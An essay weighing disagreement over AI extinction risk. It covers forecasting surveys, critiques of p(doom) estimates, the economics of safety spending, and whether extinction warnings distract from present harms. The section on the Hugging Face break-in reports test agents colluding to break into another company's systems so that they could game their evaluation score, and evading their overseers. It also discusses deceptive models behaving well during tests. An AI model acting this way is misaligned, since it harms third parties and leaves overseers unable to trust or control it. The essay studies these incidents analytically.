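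People who agree on the size of the risk might still disagree about policy. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. These totals do not show whether those who wanted to slow down were the most worried. The researchers agreed more about AI safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

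### Why debate changes so few minds

Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding, but the institute reported that "few minds were changed". In a follow-up study, sceptics and worried forecasters debated at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. These could include both the differences in values that Bristow and colleagues describe and different expectations about the world. Someone who thinks societies usually adapt in time will probably doubt many predictions of doom, whatever the technology.

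The institute asked its 2026 panel how likely AI is to cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median expert 62 per cent. In 2022, superforecasters had thought extinction about an eighth as likely as AI experts did. The two surveys had different members, but superforecasters seem to expect AI to do serious harm and to doubt that the harm would grow into extinction. Some of the 2026 forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

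Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that users can always switch off, while people in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Häggström's premise that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on. Another 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well.

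People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People may also study AI safety because they are already worried. The sample included about ten professional safety researchers, who would both know the terms and take the danger seriously. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about the engineering of current systems, so a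 sceptic could argue that worry comes from knowing too little.

Field also ran a small experiment that tests his explanation more directly. He randomly assigned each person to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of study, so the experiment does not rule out his explanation. But it gives little reason to expect that better communication would end the dispute.

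Field did find common ground, with 77 per cent of respondents agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Since 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have held both views.

### The case against relying on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified estimates of the probability of extinction from AI well enough to base restrictions on them, though they accept that people can assign probabilities to events that have never happened. They say a forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past events, a tested theory, or a good record of prediction, but that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

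Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a class always takes judgement. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but forecasters could still study failed negotiations or countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but only from present technology.

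A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper by economists, divides the danger into four component probabilities but can offer only "rough numerical guesses" for each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers written from the safety side, also acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom).

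Without a tested theory, an estimate can change depending on how the arithmetic is done. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, argues that averages mislead when the plausible values for each step in the calculation range over several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control system was about 1.6 per cent, well below many of the figures above, but it also depends on guesses about each step.

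Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good record of forecasting ordinary events, the remaining reason to trust a forecaster, is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet their scores would be nearly identical, because few questions concern such unlikely events and the penalty for each exaggeration is tiny. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably confident that the better forecaster would have the better score.

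The same rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the safety community. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but leave those aside because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That argument concerns political legitimacy and does not make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

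### Can a government do without an estimate?

Some defenders of these forecasts think it is wrong to treat a poor estimate as no estimate. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), said the argument rests on a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and can therefore apply to a unique event. This does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree that such probabilities are possible in principle.

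A better reply is that nobody can make a decision without betting on some range of probabilities. Suppose Carla, a third member of Ana and Ben's board, refuses to give a figure for the risk of extinction but still has to vote. On the assumptions Ana and Ben share, the deception test is expected to save more lives than the hospital audit if the risk within ten years exceeds 0.25 per cent. If Carla votes for the audit because she expects it to save more lives, she is betting that the risk is lower than that.

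Carla could answer that she does not multiply unsupported guesses by eight billion. Her vote would then imply no probability, but she would have to defend the rule behind it, which favours measurable dangers. That rule would protect the board from Pascal's mugging but also stop it from preparing for any unprecedented disaster.

Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know that if the subject is too uncertain for forecasts. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well. Their preference for resilience partly meets this demand, because better-defended hospitals are useful either way. The demand is harder to meet when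 they advise against a restriction that would matter only if the risk were high.

Defenders also point out that public bodies often have to rely on expert judgement when data are scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and then revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require precautions. This is a fair precedent for acting on expert judgement about large but survivable disasters, but weaker support for extinction estimates, because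 experts know far more about fraud and cyberattacks than about extinction.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers also make forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for events near enough to check. The 2026 panel's forecast of smaller disasters is an example. Its experts thought that if such a disaster happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a three in ten chance by 2035. But doing well on that forecast would not show who was right about extinction.

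There is also a problem with using low estimates to argue against regulation, as a comment on Hanania's article points out. Optimistic forecasters may give low estimates partly because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If a government decides from those estimates that restrictions are unnecessary, it removes one of the reasons they were low. Similarly, an astronomer who expects engineers to deflect an asteroid might put the chance of impact near zero, but that estimate wouldn't justify cancelling the deflection mission.

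A single p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to policy. A pair of estimates, one with a precaution and one without, is more useful. The Delphi panel gave such pairs, and expected only five risks to stay above 10 per cent with cost-effective precautions. These estimates are no better tested than the others, but they bear on the choice a government faces. Governments would still have to decide how much money to spend and what rules to impose at a given probability.

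### How soon, as distinct from how likely

Forecasts of advanced AI vary as widely as forecasts of catastrophe. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares his forecast with one from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The events are different, but people who expected AI to be able to build its own successor would probably also expect a large acceleration.

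Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. The project's members put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10 to 30 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a wider range of dates. He puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also expects adoption to take time, and sees an even chance that at least ten more years will pass before AI does half of those jobs.

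In AI Impacts' survey, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts does not fully understand it. Quoting only one of these dates hides how much the question affected the answer.

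People have long suspected that forecasters always expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses this "moving horizon" but warns that the data are limited. AI Impacts' surveys do not fit the pattern well. Their forecast put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the expected date moved nearly two decades earlier.

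Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought it did. More than half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. A law or grant programme that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore cause disputes about whether it had arrived.

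The date matters because different projects help at different times. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the chance of extinction from AI is 10 per cent, but disagree about when it would happen. The deception test is useful only for the next ten years. Another applicant wants to train young researchers. Their work would start to help in ten years and then remove half a millionth of the remaining danger. That is half the test's proportional effect, because nobody yet knows what later systems will look like.

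Ana and Ben agree on how likely extinction is, but they want to fund different projects because they disagree about when the danger will come. Ana thinks half of it falls within the decade. She expects the test to save 400 lives and the training to save 200, so she votes for the test. Ben thinks only a tenth falls within the decade, so he expects the test to save 80 lives and the training 360, and he votes for the training.

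Short timelines do not always favour spending more. If a dangerous system is two years away, a seven-year research programme will finish too late to help, and money for monitoring existing models may do more good. A distant danger can still require immediate spending. If the danger is twenty years away and a training programme takes twenty years to produce results, funders need to start now.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

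After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them so that they could game it.

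People who worry about loss of control think the attack matches several of their predictions. The agents worked together to pursue a goal that people had given them, in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI's researchers did not know what was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of the news agency's report. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described the attack as partly what "doomers" had long feared. If agents can evade their supervisors for the sake of a test score, a more capable system might do so for something that matters more.

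The Breakthrough Journal's essayists blame such incidents on poor security and training that rewarded cheating, which implies that the remedy is to improve both. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards. They compare the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until it fails. The analogy is flawed because test pilots avoid putting other people's property at risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

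Both readings fit the known facts, which limits how far the incident should change anyone's estimate. The size of the change depends on how much more likely such an incident would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Suppose Ana and Ben both think it would be twice as likely. Bayes' rule then doubles the odds each gives to catastrophe. Ana's 10 per cent becomes about 18 per cent and Ben's 1 per cent becomes about 2 per cent, so they remain far apart even though both have learned from the evidence. A sceptic who thinks careless security makes such break-ins equally likely in either world has no reason to change his estimate.

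*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. Further incidents might eventually have this effect if people agree on what the incidents mean. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, but these could be explained equally well by uncontrollable models or by bad security practices shared among companies racing one another.

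Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Extinction is not a useful test, but each camp can say in advance what would change its mind about the steps that might lead to it. Sceptics who blame poor security should become more worried if a released model, with its normal safeguards on and no training that rewarded cheating, escaped from a well-secured system and resisted attempts to shut it down. It would be more worrying still if the behaviour kept returning after several companies had repaired the faults in their training.

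Worried researchers should lower their estimates if ordinary security and better training stopped such incidents while models became much more capable. Good behaviour alone would persuade few of them, because they expect a deceptive system to behave well during tests. They would have more reason to relax if researchers could reliably find deception that colleagues had planted in a model by examining its internal workings, and then found none in the models that companies were about to release.

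## How much a disputed risk justifies spending

Economists have tried to work out how much a government should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe when nobody knows how likely one is. They multiply the reduction in risk from the spending by the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, then compare the result with the cost.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

American agencies compare lives with dollars using the "value of a statistical life", which measures what people will give up to make their own lives slightly safer, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Agencies estimate such figures by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how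 much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley cite, was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Suppose extinction would kill 340 million Americans and each statistical life is worth $10 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. Even a cut of 0.001 percentage points would be worth $34 billion. The calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

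These answers little more than double from the bottom of the department's range to the top, but estimates of how much risk a programme removes can differ far more. A $10 billion research programme would be a bargain if it cut the risk by 0.001 points, but a waste if it cut it by 0.0001 points, which is worth only $3.4 billion. Nobody can tell those two programmes apart in advance, so the argument is about how much risk a dollar removes.

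The size of the risk still matters, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. Ben puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years at 0.1 per cent, so by his estimate a cut of 0.1 percentage points would eliminate the risk. Ana puts it at 5 per cent, so by hers the same cut would remove one-fiftieth of it.

### How much people would give up

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to Covid, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending about 5 per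 cent of GDP annually if the money removed the whole risk.

Jones built a model in which a selfish, average person divides each year's income between consumption and safety. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or becomes harmless. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent without precautions. Spending an entire year's GDP on safety would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, optimal spending on safety is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade.

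Because these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in nearly two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The main result does not fit Jones's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. By his calculation, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them. The formula seems to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in decades of income.

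On Jones's assumptions, spending the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP removes about 0.7 per cent of the removable risk, a reduction worth about 0.4 per cent of a year's GDP. Each dollar buys roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the main case is nothing.

A result from computer security also suggests that 15.8 per cent is too high. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb's finding that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it expects from a breach. Those assumptions may not hold for extinction, but Jones's recommended spending exceeds his entire expected loss, which is about 120 per cent of a year's GDP.

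Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile after the correction. If the risk were 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety. Early projects might also be much more effective than Jones assumes. But his conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases needs recalculating.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, for ever, to remove the existential risk from AI. In one example, AI has already taken over society's main decisions. It has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, and a further 1 per cent chance of doing so fifty years later because nobody can correct its goals. They find that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year to remove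 both risks.

This figure is high because of how they measure wellbeing. They use a logarithmic scale, on which losing 1 per cent of consumption lowers wellbeing by about a hundredth of a unit, whether someone is rich or poor. Their results imply that being alive at today's standard of living is worth nearly 11 units. A 1 per cent chance of losing 11 units is as bad as losing 0.11 units for certain, which is roughly the loss from giving up a tenth of one's consumption.

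The figure of 11 units depends on how poor someone would have to be for life to be no better than death. The results imply a threshold of about one 47,000th of present consumption, or little more than a dollar a year for an average American. If the threshold were a thousand times higher, the lowest price in this example would fall from 12 per cent of consumption to about 5 per cent.

The planner's aversion to risk matters even more. In this model it also determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. On the logarithmic scale, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction in return for that growth. With the somewhat greater aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept a chance of no more than 0.28 per cent.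 Wellbeing then has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. This more cautious planner would give up almost all consumption to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows how to combine the attitudes of billions of people into a single number, and advise caution about their results.

They also say that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger is consistent with their example, and so with giving up 10 per cent of consumption. That comparison is misleading because the example begins after AI has taken over. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, AI has a 50 per cent chance of surpassing people at all economically valuable work, and then a 1 per cent chance of taking over. The planner therefore has only one chance in 200 of facing the situation in the example, and should pay roughly one two-hundredth as much beforehand.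 That is about 0.06 per cent of consumption, or more than $10 billion a year for the United States, which is still enough to justify a large programme if it removes the danger.

### How much risk the money removes

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much safety is worth but don't consider whether it can be bought. Shulman and Thornley assess a specific package of precautions against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They discount this benefit by 7 per cent a year, because it may not arrive until the end of the decade, which reduces it to $646 billion.

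That is a comfortable margin, and they chose cautious figures throughout. But if the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion, which might not cover the cost. Both the cut of 0.1 points and the 0.5 points they consider a better estimate are only judgements.

Only a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, would also go to AI safety and governance. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, which is worthwhile even if extinction is impossible. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Someone could accept that calculation and still doubt the case for the AI spending. By the same method, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ana would easily believe it could. Ben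 might too, since that reduction is less than a sixtieth of the risk he expects this decade, but neither of them could point to a past programme that achieved one.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the resources used for safety research in computing power instead of dollars. Gan models an AI company over the eighteen months in which its systems progress from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At first the company uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make its systems more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project.

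In the model, a regulator requires more safety research, and customers give up some service as a result. The best plans put more than a third of the computing power into safety at the start and reduce that share later, because early discoveries protect people for longer and customers have less computing power to lose at that stage.

| Services customers give up during the period | Chance of catastrophe |
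|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 30% |

Giving up the first 11.5 per cent of services lowers the danger by 24 percentage points. When the sacrifice rises from 34.5 to 69.1 per cent, customers lose three times as much, but the danger falls by only 6 points. If the danger starts at 25 per cent instead, the first sacrifice reduces it to 14 per cent.

The falling returns are partly an assumption. In the model, a company has to quadruple the computing power it devotes to safety research to double the resulting discoveries. Gan also had to assume how productive that research is. The AI Futures Project judged that a stricter safety regime would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause, and sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause has this effect. He describes the results as "a conditional scenario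 built from risk judgments". The division of computing power he arrives at therefore depends on safety research working about that well, which the model does not test.

Returns can also fall because precautions overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a system for detecting outbreaks early would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point. AI safety projects might overlap in the same way. If a company already catches most deceptive models by examining their internal workings, a second test for deception will catch fewer additional ones.

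Some projects may instead depend on each other, in which case returns rise at first. A test that finds deception in an AI system is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop the system's release. Funding both the test and a regulator could achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. A government cannot tell from any of these models whether its next project is of this kind.

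### Where the next dollar should come from

Even if a large total is justified, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on AI safety and gets $34 billion of benefits, with $15 billion coming from the first billion spent and only $500 million from the last. The programme as a whole is an excellent use of money, but the government should move the last billion to something better, which could well be fairness work.

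If AI safety is badly underfunded, the next $1 billion spent on it might produce $10 billion of benefits. That would be a strong reason to spend more, but it would not show that the money should come from fairness work. A government should first cut whatever does the least good per dollar, such as a road that hardly anyone uses, and should cut fairness work only if the next dollar spent there would do less good than a dollar spent on anything else it could cut.

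In Jones's model, the money for safety research comes from people's consumption, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it. The economists do not suggest taking money from fairness work. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jones's proposal as diverting money from the AI race. Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

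Gan considers taking the extra computing power for safety from either customers or the research that makes models more capable. Slowing that research gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company will no longer need for research. Taking the computing power from customers now involves a smaller loss than slowing research only if customers would eventually get more than about 63.5 per cent of the company's computing power. That threshold rises when research already uses most of the computing power, because each cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went on something other than paying customers. On that evidence, slowing research to make models more capable is the better option in Gan's model.

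Ana and Ben's foundation faces a harder choice because it has only one grant to give. At $10 million per life, the hospital audit is worth $200 million and costs $1 million. On Ana's figures, the deception test is worth $4 billion. A government that accepted both estimates should fund both projects and cut something else. The foundation can fund only one, so Ana has good reason to choose the test if her figures are right. Her case depends on those figures for this particular test. The claim that society should spend 1 per cent of GDP on AI safety would not justify her vote, because it would be just as true if the test were useless.

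### Putting a price on discrimination

The hospital audit is easy to value because it prevents deaths. Much discrimination does other kinds of damage, such as a night in a cell or a rejected job application. To value a new rule that reduces wrongful arrests, an economist would first need to know how many there are and how many the rule would prevent. The economist could not work out either number from the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff.

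The economist would then need to put a price on an arrest like Williams's. Detroit paid him $300,000, but a settlement also reflects the cost of going to court and the chance of losing. It leaves out the effect on other residents, who may now fear the police or be angry about how the police treat people. Surveys could ask residents how much they would pay for a rule that prevented such arrests, much as surveys ask what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death.

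American agencies have already done something similar. Shulman and Thornley describe a Justice Department analysis of a rule that made public buildings more accessible to people in wheelchairs. The department counted what people who did not use wheelchairs would pay for others to have access. It concluded that the benefits would justify the costs even if those people would pay only pennies each on average. It also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, to help justify a rule against sexual violence in prisons.

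Shulman and Thornley use this idea to argue for refuges that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for them, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion. The same amount would be justified for fairness if Americans would pay as much to stop police from relying on false matches. Better surveys could therefore correct some of the imbalance between a risk with an official price and a harm without one.

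But willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. Suppose 1,000 people in a rich district would each give $50 to have their hospital's software checked for bias, while 1,000 people in a poor district could each spare only $5. The audit would be valued at $50,000 in the rich district and $5,000 in the poor one, even if bias did more harm in the poor one. Agencies largely avoid this problem for deaths by applying an average value to everyone. They could do the same for discrimination, but it would have to be a deliberate choice, because the survey answers alone would give the poor district a lower value.

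Growiec and Prettner leave out distribution in another way. Their calculations use total consumption, so taking $1,000 from a poor family and giving it to a rich one makes no difference to the results. They acknowledge setting aside aversion to inequality, which their general formula can include. Under the most extreme form of that aversion, only the worst-off person counts. An economist could choose something in between, but surveys of spending can't settle how much extra weight poor people deserve, because that is a moral question.

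Rights are even harder to fit into cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a million residents of a city each value quicker arrests at $5 a year, and the software that makes them possible leads to ten wrongful arrests that each cause $300,000 of harm. The benefit is $5 million and the harm is $3 million, so the software passes the test. Someone who believes people have a right not to be arrested on such weak evidence would object even if the benefit were $50 million. The city could respect that right by first ruling out such arrests, as Detroit agreed to do, and then using cost-benefit analysis to choose among the remaining ways to catch robbers.

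The method may also misjudge extinction, because its values come from small risks to individuals, while extinction would kill everyone at once. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death might not have $100,000 to avoid a one-in-100 chance, so multiplying may overstate what people would pay. On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to humanity, because after an ordinary death others survive and have children.

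## Whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms

Funding AI safety does not necessarily take money from work on fairness, but many critics of extinction warnings think the warnings draw attention away from that work. In 2023, most people on each side of this dispute asserted their view without evidence. Researchers have since gathered some evidence, mainly from surveys and web searches.

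### Fixed and growing pools of attention

In Häggström's model, any attention AI safety gains comes from AI ethics if total attention is fixed, but both can gain if warnings about extinction increase the total enough.

Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles about AI each month, 5 on extinction and 15 on present harms. A well-known researcher resigns with a warning, and the paper adds 10 articles on extinction. If the total stays at 20, articles on present harms fall from 15 to 5. If the editor takes space from sport and raises the total to 35, there is room for 20 articles on present harms. If the total rises to only 27, there is room for 12, three fewer than before, even though the paper is running more articles about AI.

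The effect may also change over time, with warnings about extinction reducing coverage of present harms at first and increasing it later. Many reporters cover a fixed subject, so this week's story about extinction probably replaces another story about technology. But over several months, editors can move reporters over from other subjects, as many did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The effect of extinction warnings on attention could also differ between people and institutions. Someone can easily worry about both extinction and biased software, but a newspaper's front page has room for only a few stories.

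### What people think after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest experiments on the question. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they surveyed 10,800 people online in February, May and June 2024. All lived in the United States except 1,500 British participants in May.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

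Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The February survey covered only capability, the May survey covered likelihood and impact, and the June survey covered all three.

People who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. If extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, the same people should have become less concerned about those harms.

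| What participants rated about immediate harms | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
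| Their impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some results will look convincing by luck.

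Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than noise. The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the critics would predict. This decrease narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is a reason not to consider the matter settled.

The effect seen in May did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Judging by its unadjusted P value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. An effect as large as May's therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

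Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their paper's title makes a stronger claim. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first two surveys to rank outcomes, but they base their published conclusion on the separate ratings.

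The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of reading about extinction in addition to whatever people would have read anyway. Critics fear that stories about extinction will replace stories about bias. That would happen when editors choose which stories to run, so an experiment on readers cannot detect it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple theory that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms. It treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. This distinction between individuals and institutions is about right. The review also cites researchers who think influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

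In 2023, for a course project on AI safety, Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias and varied which subject came first. People asked about safety first considered bias no less important and were no less willing to fund research on it, and they were somewhat more supportive of policies against it. People asked about bias first were no less concerned about safety.

This is weak evidence. Only one of six comparisons gave a positive result, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one by chance about a quarter of the time. If the two groups were equal in size, Friedrich would probably also have missed any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a few survey questions to have.

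### Searches, followers and policy in 2023

Erich Grunewald works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. In late 2023 he looked beyond stated opinions and examined what had happened to AI ethics since that spring's extinction warnings.

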